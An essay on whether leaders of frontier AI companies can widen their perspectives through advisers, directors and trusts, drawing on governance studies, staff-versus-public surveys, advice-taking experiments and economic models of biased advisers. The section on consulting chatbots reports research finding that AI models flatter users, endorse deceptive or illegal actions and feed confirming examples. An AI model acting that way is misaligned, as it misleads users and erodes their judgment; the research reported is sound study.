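# Can AI company leaders broaden their perspectives through outside advisers and governance?

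## Who makes the decisions at AI companies, and how far do their views differ from other people's?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. At each one, a chief executive and a handful of colleagues decide what to train, how long to test it, which uses to forbid and when to release it. These choices affect people who have no say in the company and may never have bought anything from it, such as a translator who gets less work or a hospital that has to defend itself against an attacker with better tools.

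People who worry about such a small group making the decisions often propose bringing in outsiders. The mildest version is an outside adviser, who is not an employee and whose views leaders are free to reject. Stronger versions give outsiders a vote or the power to choose who votes. Any of these might broaden what leaders consider without changing what they do. Whether their actions change depends largely on who makes the decisions to begin with.

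### Who decides on a release

Under company law, shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints a chief executive to run the business. Directors must take reasonable care and put the company's interests ahead of their own, but they otherwise have wide discretion. Courts in Delaware, where most American startups incorporate, rarely overturn a business decision that disinterested directors made in good faith and on reasonable information.

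Suppose an AI company has trained a model that is far better than its predecessor at finding security flaws in software. Defenders could use it to repair their systems, and criminals could use it to break in. The company can release the model to everyone, offer it to selected customers, or wait.

An internal safety group usually reviews the model first. Its members test the model for dangerous abilities, compare the results with limits the company has set for itself, and write a recommendation. They may know more about the model's hazards than anyone else at the company, but they work for the person they are advising. The chief executive or a deputy then weighs their findings against other concerns, including customers' demands and a rival's expected launch.

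Most boards approve the general safety policy, hear reports and set the chief executive's pay, but do not vote on individual products. They can also dismiss the chief executive, who therefore has some reason to take their questions seriously even if they never use that power. A board can reserve a particular decision for itself or hand it to a committee. For example, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can require safety changes or halt a model's release.

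Controlling shareholders are the least directly involved in the release but may have the most power over it, since whoever holds more than half the votes can replace the directors. At Meta, the controlling shareholder is also the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He owns shares that carry ten votes each, and if the board dismissed him, it could expect him to replace its members.

Investors in a startup normally take seats on its board. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), a legal study of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI, explains that a venture capital firm usually buys shares with special rights and appoints one or more directors, who then have a voice in hiring senior managers, approving budgets and selling the company. But a board seat does not by itself give an investor control. In one of the study's cases, an investor with about 15% of the shares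 in FairX, a startup that set out to create a futures exchange, appointed one of its three directors. That director opposed selling FairX to the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, but the two founders outvoted him and Coinbase bought it for almost $280 million.

AI developers have altered this pattern in various ways. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The purpose Anthropic states in its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is to build and look after advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough holding sue over how directors balance these interests, so the people the purpose is meant to benefit cannot enforce it. Anthropic has also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust ("the Trust"), whose trustees have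 no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors.

Investors and staff can also have power that none of this captures, because a company cannot do without them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor when Fan and Nguyen wrote, had no seat on the board and in July 2024 gave up its right to send an observer. But a large part of its investment was in computing services, which OpenAI needed to train its models. In November 2023, nearly 670 of OpenAI's about 700 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated the chief executive it had just dismissed.

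### How an outside view gets in

Outsiders can enter this structure at several points. The table runs from the least formal power to the most.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the outsider | What the outsider can do when the leader disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Private confidant, such as a friend or former colleague | The leader | Argue again |
| Paid consultant | The leader or a manager | Put the objection in a written report |
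| Advisory council, a standing group of outside advisers without power to bind the company | The company | Object as a group, or resign publicly |
| Public consultation, in which a company asks many ordinary people for their views | The company, or a polling firm it hires | Point to a published result, if the company agreed to publish |
| Resident evaluator, an outside safety tester with access close to that of an employee | The company and the testing organisation, by agreement | Publish findings, within agreed limits |
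| Independent director, a board member who is not an executive and has no major business tie to the company | Shareholders, or another body with the right to appoint | Vote against the leader and, with a majority, dismiss the leader |
| Trustee who appoints directors | Usually the existing trustees | Replace the directors |

This ranking reflects formal power, which can be a poor guide to influence. A chief executive may call an old friend before every hard decision and only half listen in board meetings. But the chief executive chose that friend, probably because they get along, and can stop calling, while a director is harder to avoid. Trustees, by contrast, can reshape the whole board but may hear about a particular release only after it has happened.

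### Three tests

Claims that an outsider "had an impact" can refer to several different events. For example, an adviser who has worked in hospitals might warn the chief executive that many hospitals run old software and would need three months to prepare for the model that finds security flaws.

An adviser's warning was heard if it reached the person making the decision in time and that person understood it. Dated minutes or a memo would show that it arrived. To show understanding, the executive should be able to restate the argument in a form the adviser would accept. A press release announcing a new council shows only that a channel exists.

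*The leader's mind changed* if the executive now believes something different, for example that attacks on hospitals are more likely than they had thought. To show this, somebody has to record the executive's opinion both before and after the conversation. Memory is not reliable enough, because people tend to recall their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. Leaders' public claims to have learned a great deal are also weak evidence, since they have reasons to make such claims whether or not they are true.

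*The decision changed* if the leader chose differently than they would have without the outside view. This is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe what the leader would otherwise have decided. For a single decision, the best evidence is a plan recorded before the advice, a later departure from it in the direction the adviser urged, and some reason to rule out other causes, such as a technical fault or a new law. Comparing several similar decisions, some made with the advice and some without, would be stronger evidence.

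Evidence of influence on company decisions is usually incomplete, as a recent case involving insiders shows. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), which relays reporting by the news site Axios, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, abandoned a plan for a further $25 million in political spending. Axios offered this as an example of researchers' growing influence over company strategy. To credit the researchers with the change, one would also need to know what Brockman would have done if they had kept quiet.

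The three do not always occur together. A board majority can force a delay on a chief executive who still thinks the warning is silly, which changes the decision but nobody's views, except perhaps the directors'. An executive can also come to share the adviser's fear and still release the model on schedule, on the grounds that a competitor will release one next week.

### How far insiders' expectations differ

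All of this would matter less if the leaders already shared other people's views. The best recent measurement of the difference comes from Anthropic, whose researchers put largely the same questions to the company's staff and to the American public in August 2026. In October, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reported that 91% of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

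The two groups largely agreed on what AI can do now, but they differed on how fast it will advance and how useful it is to them. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought that by 2030 AI would be capable of 80% or more of the work they do now. Among staff, 59% said AI cut a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of adults who used AI at work. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment generally, and by about the same amount.

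Comparing the public with staff needs some care because the two samples were drawn differently. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the study, describes both. The public sample was 10,980 adults from a volunteer online panel, weighted to match the adult population, and only half of them answered about 2030 (the rest answered about 2027). The staff sample was 1,334 people from every department who responded to an internal poll, and it was not weighted. Adults could also choose "don't know", which 12% to 21% did depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. Staff had no such option, though they could skip a question. Counting the "don't knows" as people who did not expect a Nobel-level discovery lowers the public's 39% to somewhere between 31% and 34%. The gap between the public and staff remains clear after allowing for these differences.

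Sacher and colleagues also used an economic model to calculate the growth implied by each person's answers. According to Park, the median adult's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, and the median employee's by 17.1%. An economy doubles in about thirteen years at the lower rate and in less than four and a half at the higher one. Someone who expects the faster growth will think differently about how much time society has to adjust and whether a three-month delay is long.

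Still, the respondents were staff from every department rather than executives, so the survey is evidence about the views of the people who work around these leaders. The company said explicitly that their answers were not its own forecast. There seems to be no comparable poll of the dozen or so people who decide on releases, and a poll of so few people would not mean much.

It also measured expectations, not values. The polling organisation Pew Research Center found a similar gap in a 2025 report, in which 56% of AI experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of US adults. Wiblin, summarising a podcast interview with Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, describes the difference between a wary public and optimistic insiders as "night and day". People still use AI for chores despite their wariness.

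Experts differ among themselves, however, and some share the public's worries about AI. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, polled US adults in May 2026 for Elon University and found that 69% thought AI would weaken bonds between people and 64% thought it would undermine our sense of purpose. Technology pioneers, policymakers and scholars had raised some of the same fears when the university canvassed them for an earlier report. So a company could easily hear these worries from someone with technical standing.

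### Who joins, who stays, and what the company does to them

People at AI developers may see things differently from outsiders partly because of who chooses to join these companies. Fan and Nguyen describe a "bubble world" around the companies that build the largest models. Because nobody knows which of these companies will win, some investment firms have put money into several competitors, and so have the big technology companies, which supply the computing power. A founder who asks a second backer for advice may therefore be hearing from someone with stakes in the same group of competitors as the first.

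When Sam Altman was planning OpenAI in 2015, he suggested to Elon Musk that the two of them and three others govern it. The technology was to be used for the good of the world, and where it was not obvious what that required, "the 5 of us would decide". Only Altman and Musk sat on the first board, and Altman admitted to having very little experience of nonprofit organisations. Fan and Nguyen think it highly unlikely that the founders had the expertise to work out what was best for the rest of humanity. That criticism is fair, although it is hard to name five people who would have had that expertise. Fan and Nguyen's evidence covers only ownership and appointments. It shows that the same investors and many of the same people recur, which is reason to suspect, but not to conclude, that the same ideas do too.

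Selection affects employees too. People who think powerful AI is impossible have little reason to apply to a company founded to build it, and those who think building it is deeply wrong have even less. Fan and Nguyen report that some early OpenAI researchers turned down offers worth several times as much as the ones they accepted because they believed in the project. Employees who later lose that belief can leave, and those who stay get promoted. After some years, a company's leaders can hold quite similar views even if nobody has changed their mind.

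Group effects are changes in people's views after they join a company. Money is the most obvious cause. Competition for talent has pushed some researchers' pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, International Business Times reports, and it is uncomfortable to conclude that a company paying you that much should slow down. Status has a similar effect, since colleagues admire the people who release impressive models. Shared assumptions are harder to notice. If everyone at a company assumes that a rival will build the technology regardless, nobody has to defend that assumption, and newcomers absorb it.

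A single poll of current staff cannot show whether Anthropic's employees already expected rapid progress when they were selected or raised their expectations later under the group's influence. That would require surveying the same people before they joined and again a few years later, including those who had left. The difference matters in practice because an outsider who joins the board and receives a large block of shares may not have been selected for these expectations but may still adopt them from the group.

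Views also differ within the companies. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company divided among true believers, people who hope to profit from its stock market listing, and effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good using evidence and argument. Some allies who helped build Anthropic have since fallen out with it.

### Better informed, or just different?

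Insiders, however, may differ from the public because they know more. They see models before release and use them all day. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, interactive AI agents, programs that carry out tasks largely on their own, were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Output per person had also risen, in both code and sales. People who have watched that happen have grounds for expecting more of it. Sacher and colleagues lean towards this explanation. In their view, staff and the public seem to share a theory of the labour market but to have had different experiences of what AI can do. When the pollsters repeated the public survey in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%, a small move towards the staff's view.

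I would not want to lean on that one move, but the reply has force where the question has a factual answer. -

By 2030, either 91% of the staff or most of the public will have been wrong about the Nobel-level discovery, and recording such forecasts now is the way to learn who was better informed. Other gaps are less informative. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) notes that staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while employed adults expected it to be able to do 28% of theirs, but the two groups do different jobs, so both could be right.

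Understanding AI gives an executive no special knowledge of how job losses affect a town, or of how much risk other people are willing to bear. It also does not give the executive permission to decide for them, and people could still object on those grounds even if all the executive's forecasts were right. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, and LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how the technology develops, while 43% trusted independent experts.

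Another reply is that these executives already receive plenty of criticism. Their own researchers press them on safety, sometimes in public, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have joined campaigns to influence policy. Outside the companies, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. The same post discusses a reply by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to one of its critics, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. A month later, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) published a long critique, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*. It argues, among other things, that Anthropic plans to build a lead over its rivals and then use that time for safety research, but that the lead will probably be less than a month.

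That criticism is detailed and well informed, but it comes from people who already share much of the company's view of where AI is going. An executive who read all of it would know the case against the strategy very well, but might still have heard little from the hospital or the translator.

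## Do powerful people use the advice they are given?

Suppose the hospital adviser does get a meeting with the chief executive, who listens to the end. Psychologists have studied for decades how much people change their opinions after hearing advice, mostly with variations on one experiment. A participant estimates a quantity, such as the year of a historical event or the value of the coins in a jar, then sees another person's estimate and can revise their own. Many researchers pay a little extra for accurate answers, so that participants have a reason to use good advice.

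The usual measure is the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the person moves after hearing it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 means they moved halfway toward it, and 1 means they adopted it. Researchers leave out cases where the person and the adviser agreed from the start, because the bottom of the fraction is then zero.

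Suppose the chief executive thinks a hospital with old software has a 10% risk of a break-in within three months of the model's release. The adviser says 50%, and the chief executive moves to 22%. That is 12 of the 40 points between their estimates, so the adviser's estimate got a weight of 0.3. If 40% of such hospitals then had a break-in, the chief executive's final estimate was 18 points too low. Averaging the two original estimates would have given 30%, which is 10 points too low.

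### When averaging helps

Averaging works because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel. Here the chief executive started 30 points too low and the adviser was 10 points too high, so the midpoint was only 10 points off. If both had been too low, their errors would not have cancelled, and the midpoint's error would have been the average of the two. Averaging can therefore be worse than following the better of the two people, but it is never worse, on average, than picking one of them at random.

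The gain from averaging two people's estimates depends on how similar their errors are. If they are equally accurate and neither tends to guess high or low, averaging multiplies their typical error by √((1 + r)/2), where r is the correlation between their errors. The typical error falls by about 29% if their errors are uncorrelated, but only about 5% if the correlation is 0.8. An investor who has read the same reports as the chief executive and shares the same assumptions is probably closer to the 5% case. Someone who runs a hospital may be more useful despite knowing much less about AI.

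Averaging also fails when the adviser is much less accurate than the chief executive. If their mistakes are unrelated, the average beats the chief executive's own estimate only while the adviser's typical error is less than about 1.7 (the square root of three) times the chief executive's. A more accurate adviser should get more than half the weight. If the adviser's typical error is half the chief executive's, the best weight is 0.8. *Context of advice*, a chapter on these experiments, notes that giving an expert's estimate equal weight still discounts it.

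### Most people move too little

*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) reports three studies in which people gave more weight to their own opinions than to advice, a tendency psychologists call egocentric discounting. Participants also formed opinions of their advisers quickly, and an adviser could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. An outside adviser whose first warning turns out to be a false alarm may therefore find it hard to regain trust.

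The largest summary, *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022), pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it was poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice was good. This information about quality was the only feature examined that independently predicted how much people moved. Bailey and colleagues found no effect of age or gender. How a company introduces an adviser therefore matters, and a title can add weight to bad advice as easily as to good advice.

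One explanation for discounting advice is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but see only the adviser's number. If so, an adviser who can explain their reasoning should have more influence than these experiments suggest. Another explanation is that discounting is a sensible habit. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* concedes that participants would earn more by taking more advice, but argues that outside the experiment, trusting people too much can turn out very badly. Chief executives face this risk because many of the people who advise them want something.

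### What power adds

*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See et al., 2011) reports four studies of whether power makes people discount advice more. One surveyed 208 people about to start a business degree, most of whom still worked full-time. Participants rated their own power at work, and about four coworkers per participant rated how open that participant was to other people's input. Those who reported more power were rated less open, but the link was weak. After adjusting for gender, length of acquaintance and general reputation as a leader, each extra point on the six-point power scale went with a drop of 0.05 points on the six-point openness scale.

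In another study, 63 students estimated the tuition fees of seven universities and then saw answers that were correct to the nearest hundred dollars. The more powerful the students generally felt in their relationships, the less they changed their estimates. But neither this study nor the survey could show that power made people ignore advice, because confidence may lead people both to gain power and to ignore advice.

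To test that, See and colleagues tried to make people feel powerful. They asked 254 adults to estimate the value of three jars of coins and then to write for two minutes about a time when they had power, a time when they lacked it, or what they had eaten lately. Everyone then saw an adviser's estimates and could revise their own. Those who had written about having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 in the group that wrote about lacking power and 0.26 in the group that wrote about meals. They were also more confident in their first estimates, which were no more accurate than anyone else's.

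A final experiment, with 126 students, returned to tuition fees and used earlier students' real, fallible guesses as the advice. Students who felt powerful (the high-power group) gave the advice a weight of 0.19, and the low-power group gave it 0.25. The high-power group's final answers missed by $10,015 on average and the low-power group's by $8,748, a gap that could plausibly be chance (p = 0.086). There is stronger evidence that the high-power group lost more accuracy by not always averaging their own guesses with the advice. Their answers were $1,542 worse than if they had done so, compared with $498 worse for the low-power group (p = 0.013).

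These effects are modest. In the hospital example, a drop of 0.06 to 0.09 in the weight of advice would leave the chief executive's final estimate about two to four points lower. The discounting that nearly everybody does has a larger effect. A chief executive who gave the advice a weight of 0.26, as found among the people who wrote about meals, would end up almost ten points below the average of the two figures.

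*Power, competitiveness, and advice taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) reported much larger effects from a similar writing exercise. In one of its four experiments, 132 students estimated the value of coins in jars. The weight of advice was 0.14 for those who had written about having power and 0.63 for those who had written about someone else having power over them. In another, 199 students guessed people's weight from photographs, after learning that their adviser had been either among the top 5% of performers or average. The low-power group completely ignored the average adviser on 31% of their judgments and the expert on 7%. The high-power group ignored the average adviser on 53% and the expert on 56%, so expertise made no difference to them.

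Tost and colleagues suggest that powerful people see an expert adviser as a rival. Participants who felt powerful reported feeling more competitive when their adviser was an expert, and more confident in their own answers. In the last experiment, all 202 participants wrote about having power, and the researchers then told them they would later either compete or cooperate with the adviser. Those expecting to compete ignored the expert on 39% of their judgments, compared with 15% for those expecting to cooperate. If powerful people do see experts as rivals, a company would do better to present an outside expert as a colleague on a shared problem than as a check on the chief executive.

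That result calls for serious caution because Harvard revoked the tenure of one of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, in May 2025 after accusations of data fraud, as Lee, Mao and Paulus reported in *Harvard Revokes Tenure From Francesca Gino*. Those accusations concerned other papers. She maintains her innocence and has sued the university, according to Poets & Quants' *After Losing Tenure Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence* (2025). On the website Many Co-Authors, where her collaborators reported who had handled the data for each study, both of her co-authors on the power paper said she was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments. The site's organisers have not checked these answers. None of this shows that anything is wrong with the paper, but the case that power reduces advice-taking should rest on See and colleagues, whose work did not involve her. The findings about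 experts and cooperation have no such support and need independent replication.

### Paying for advice

The same caution applies to the best-known experiments on whether people listen more to advice they have paid for. *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?* (Gino, 2008) reports an experiment in which 73 students dated events in American history. Other students' guesses were free for one set of questions and cost $4 for another. Nearly everyone took the free advice, and 56% bought the paid advice. On average, students gave paid advice a weight of 0.72 and free advice a weight of 0.46.

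People who choose to buy advice may need it more, so Gino also looked at the buyers alone. They too gave free advice much less weight (0.40 to 0.42) than paid advice. In a second study, 88 people received advice whether they wanted it or not and had to pay for half of the advice. The weights were 0.62 for paid advice and 0.42 for free advice. Gino's explanation is that people use advice they have paid for to avoid feeling that they wasted the money.

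Even if the result holds, it only partly supports hiring consultants. The advisers were other students who knew no more than the participants, so a weight of 0.72 was too high. The fee made people use the advice more without making it any better. The participants also paid out of their own earnings, whereas the company pays a consultant's bill, so a chief executive may not feel any need to get value for the money.

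### Assigned critics and real ones

An easier remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against the plan whatever their own view. In *Effects of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry on decision making*, Schwenk (1990) pooled laboratory experiments on the practice and found that people made better decisions when they received a critique of the recommended plan than when they received only an expert's recommendation.

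Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared role-players with a person who really held the minority view. The other group members produced more and better solutions when the dissenter was sincere. This is compatible with Schwenk's result, because Schwenk compared an assigned critic with no critic at all. An assigned critic seems to be better than none, but not as good as a sincere one.

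Playing devil's advocate might work less well than sincere criticism because everybody knows the critic will stop when the meeting ends, so listeners can admire the performance without answering the argument. They may even leave more comfortable with the plan after seeing it survive criticism that nobody meant. A sincere critic can also answer follow-up questions from experience. For example, a former hospital manager might know which hospital systems would fail first, while a product manager assigned to argue the hospitals' side would have to guess.

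However, neither line of research had critics address someone who could dismiss them. Sincere disagreement helps only if the person voices it, and advisers have reasons to keep quiet.

### Asking a chatbot instead

A leader can now consult an AI model in private at any hour instead of a human adviser. One danger is sycophancy, the models' tendency to agree with and flatter their users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that the models approved, on average, of 47% of a set of deceptive, immoral or illegal actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

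Cheng and colleagues also tested the effects of this flattery in three experiments with 2,405 people. Some participants read a reply to an imagined personal dispute, and others talked with a chatbot about a real dispute of their own. The replies either took the participant's side or did not. A single conversation with the flattering version made people less willing to accept responsibility and make amends. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 preprint, reports that willingness to repair the relationship fell by 28% for the imagined disputes and 10% for the live chats. Participants nevertheless trusted the flattering model more and were more likely to want to use it again. According to The Decoder, neither telling participants that the reply came from an AI nor giving it a more machine-like tone protected them.

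The flattering model was also less likely to encourage people to consider the other person's side, which would defeat the purpose for a chief executive seeking a broader perspective. However, the experiments were about quarrels between individuals, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

A chatbot can mislead people without flattering them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) had 557 people try to discover a hidden rule about number sequences with help from a chatbot. If the chatbot offers only examples that fit a person's current guess, the person becomes more confident without learning anything, because such examples would exist whether or not the guess was right. An unmodified chatbot held people back and raised their confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses. People who received examples chosen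 without regard to their guess discovered the rule about five times as often. Similarly, an executive who asks for cases in which hospitals coped well with a new threat may get an accurate list but be no closer to knowing how often hospitals cope.

More recent evidence makes the effect on confidence less clear. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes a user study from November in which participants discussed their opinions with chatbots that ranged from objective to heavily flattering. Their confidence rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, but it did not rise significantly more with the flattering chatbots. See and colleagues found a similar effect with human advice. In their final tuition experiment, participants became more confident after seeing an adviser's estimates, including the high-power group, who had made little use of them. Consulting somebody may be enough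 to make people more confident. In the November study, participants also rated the objective chatbot as less respectful than the others, so a leader who picks a model by how pleasant it is to consult will tend to pick a worse critic.

### From students to chief executives

None of these experiments tested how the heads of large companies respond to advice. The general tendency to discount advice probably applies to them too, because it appears in so many datasets, Bailey and colleagues found no sign that it fades with age, and there is no obvious reason why running a company would eliminate it.

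The size of power's effect is much less certain. A student who has spent a few minutes remembering a time in charge is a poor substitute for someone who has been in charge for ten years. Long experience of being obeyed might make the effect larger, or it might make it smaller if executives learn from expensive mistakes or get used to power and stop noticing it. The survey of working people, which found a weak link, is closer to the real setting, but its participants were 28 years old on average and had about seven people reporting to them. Field studies of chief executives and their advisers are closer still, but they lack the control of a laboratory experiment.

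The tasks differ too. The question about the jar of coins has a right answer. The adviser in the experiment is a stranger who supplies a single number, whereas an adviser at an AI company can give reasons, bring evidence and advise the leader again later. But the chief executive may have already made a public commitment, such as announcing a launch date. See and colleagues suggest that such commitments may make people discount advice even more, though they did not test this. They also suggest that advice might have more influence if leaders receive it before forming their own estimate.

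A chief executive who knows more than the adviser may also be right to give the advice little weight. The executive is likely to know more about what the company's model can do, but not about how hospitals maintain their computers. In the experiments, people who felt powerful gave advice less weight even though their first estimates were no better than anyone else's.

Finally, the weight of advice measures how much someone changes their estimate, but a release is a yes-or-no decision. If the chief executive would delay the model only for a risk to hospitals above 25%, moving from 10% to 22% is a real change of opinion that doesn't change the release date. Averaging the two estimates would have given 30%, which would have delayed the release. With a threshold of 20%, moving to 22% would have been enough to delay it.

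## When do advisers and directors say what they think?

In most experiments on advice, the researchers supply the adviser's estimate, but a real adviser has to decide whether to be honest. Someone who thinks hospitals face a 30% risk might tell the chief executive 50% to get attention, or 15% to avoid sounding hysterical and not being invited back. Economists study such choices with models, which are simplified situations where everyone has a stated aim, knows certain things and acts on them without mistakes. Four models are especially useful here because each isolates a different reason for distorting or hiding the truth.

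### Advisers who want a different outcome

Suppose that a chief executive who knew everything about hospitals would delay the release by somewhere between 0 and 100 days. The actual chief executive doesn't know how many, and considers every length equally likely. The adviser knows the number but would always like ten days more, because she cares more about hospitals and less about lost sales. The chief executive knows that she wants the extra ten days. She can say anything without penalty, and nobody can check it.

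The adviser then cannot credibly give an exact figure. If the chief executive believed her, the adviser would add ten days to the true figure. The chief executive would learn to subtract ten, so the adviser would add twenty, and before long her figures would be uninformative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proved that she can still credibly report which of a few intervals contains the true figure, but nothing more precise. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected errors in part of the proof and left the theorem unchanged.

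To find the intervals, put the delay on a scale from 0 to 1, so that the adviser's bias, b, is 0.1. Suppose she has two messages, "below c" and "above c". After the low message, the chief executive's best choice is the middle of the lower interval, c/2. After the high message, it is (1 + c)/2. The adviser will use both messages honestly only if she is indifferent between them when the truth is exactly c. At that point she wants a delay of c + b, which must therefore lie halfway between the chief executive's two choices:

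c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2]

This gives c = ½ − 2b, which is 0.3 when b is 0.1. The chief executive will wait 15 days if the adviser says "less than 30 days" and 65 if she says "more than 30 days". If the truth is 30 days, she wants 40, which is 25 days from either choice. With a bias of 0.25, c falls to 0 and the low message disappears, so her advice conveys no information.

In *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides, Jiang (2025) derives the general rule that N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. A bias of one day allows seven messages and a bias of ten days allows two. By Jiang's formula for the leader's loss, the two messages reduce the chief executive's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) from about 29 days to about 18. The adviser also loses from the vagueness. If she could bind herself to tell the exact truth, the delay would always be ten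 days shorter than she wants, but without that commitment it typically differs from what she wants by about 20 days.

"Less than 30 days" is more informative than "more than 30 days" because it leaves a range of 30 days rather than 70. An adviser known to be cautious is therefore most informative when she says there is little to worry about. An adviser who would demand the longest possible delay whatever the facts tells the chief executive nothing, as Wolitzky (2024) points out for the general case in *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT.

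A company can avoid some of this by asking different questions. Suppose it can only release now or wait 100 days. The chief executive would rather wait if the truth is above 50 days, and the adviser if it is above 40. The adviser can say which option she prefers, and the chief executive should follow her advice, because it is wrong for the chief executive only when the truth is between 40 and 50. A bias of 25 days would make her advice useless for choosing an exact delay, but her advice on this choice would still be worth following.

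Asking an adviser which of two options is better can help too. Wolitzky gives an example from the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take either one. The buyer learns nothing from this seller's praise, but the seller has no reason to lie about which good is better, and saying so raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. In the same way, an adviser who always wants more safeguards might honestly say which one to build first. This is less reliable if one option already looks better to the leader. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) show in *Pandering to Persuade* that when the leader might reject every option, advisers lean towards the better-looking one, even if both leader and adviser would be better off with another.

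### Advisers who want to be kept on

An adviser with no stake in the release may still want next year's contract. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) explains how this can make people agree with the boss even when the boss wants honesty. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, restates the model plainly. A boss pays an employee to estimate some number. Nobody will ever learn the true figure, so the boss can judge the work only by comparing it with their own rougher estimate. Careful work usually lands closer to that estimate than a lazy guess does, so paying for closeness encourages effort, but it also rewards the employee for finding out what the boss thinks.

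Suppose an adviser's research points to a 40% risk, but she has heard the chief executive mention 10%. Reporting 40% could make her look careless, so she reports 25%. The chief executive takes this as independent evidence that the risk is fairly low, even though her figure was partly based on his own. Advisers on AI are under particular pressure to adjust their estimates this way because many of their warnings concern rare or distant harms, and their contracts come up for renewal long before anyone knows whether they were right.

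Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up performance pay so that its workers stay honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) replied in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can get workers both to work hard and to tell the truth. Making employees compete with each other may not solve the problem, because in the model in *Yes Men in Tournaments* (Nyman and Cummins, 2013), competition itself can turn them into yes men.

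*Why Yes Men* points out that, if the theory is right, a boss who wanted honest work would hide their opinion until the reports were in, yet bosses with yes men usually make their opinions plain. The post suggests that these bosses may want to display dominance, or to impress their own superiors, who also judge them by whether their staff agree with them. Chief executives have no superior in the usual sense, but they have investors to impress. One reader replied that disagreeing with management had been more fashionable where they worked, and guessed that this was more common in engineering. That may well be true of AI companies, whose researchers criticise their leaders quite openly. But an outside adviser on a one-year contract is in a weaker position to disagree than a researcher whom rival companies would like to hire.

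### Advisers who hold a different opinion

Now suppose the adviser wants what the chief executive wants, but she thinks hospitals need 30 days and the chief executive thinks they need 20. Each knows what the other believes. She can look for evidence, such as a survey of hospitals' software, though she may not find any. She can withhold any evidence she finds, but she cannot forge it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats models with this rule as one of two main families. In the other, which includes Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser can lie without penalty.

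Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, found that the disagreement makes the adviser work harder. Suppose she and the chief executive would each give the survey and their own earlier opinion equal weight. She expects the survey to point to about 30 days, which would move the chief executive from 20 to 25. An adviser who already agreed with the chief executive would also want a more accurate decision, but would lack this additional reason to find the survey. The chief executive expects the survey to point to 20 and change nothing, but the adviser's effort depends only on what she believes.

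The same disagreement also makes her hide some results. After any survey result, she would still want five days more than the chief executive. If she comes back with nothing, the chief executive will suspect that she found something reassuring and kept quiet, and might choose 19 days rather than 20. She will then hide any result that would lead the chief executive to choose a number of days between 9 and 19. She will reveal a still more reassuring result, because it will have convinced her too. Che and Kartik call the chief executive's suspicion a "prejudicial effect", and she has another reason to look for evidence she can show, because she wants to avoid it.

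Che and Kartik prove that when advisers choose how hard to work, a chief executive does better with one whose opinion is at least slightly different than with one who agrees from the start. When the difference is small, the harm from hidden evidence is negligible compared with the benefit of the adviser's extra work. If effort were fixed, an adviser who agreed and hid nothing would be best. The proof does not establish how large the difference should be. It also assumes that every adviser is equally able, so a hospital manager who knows things the chief executive doesn't would be worth more than the model implies.

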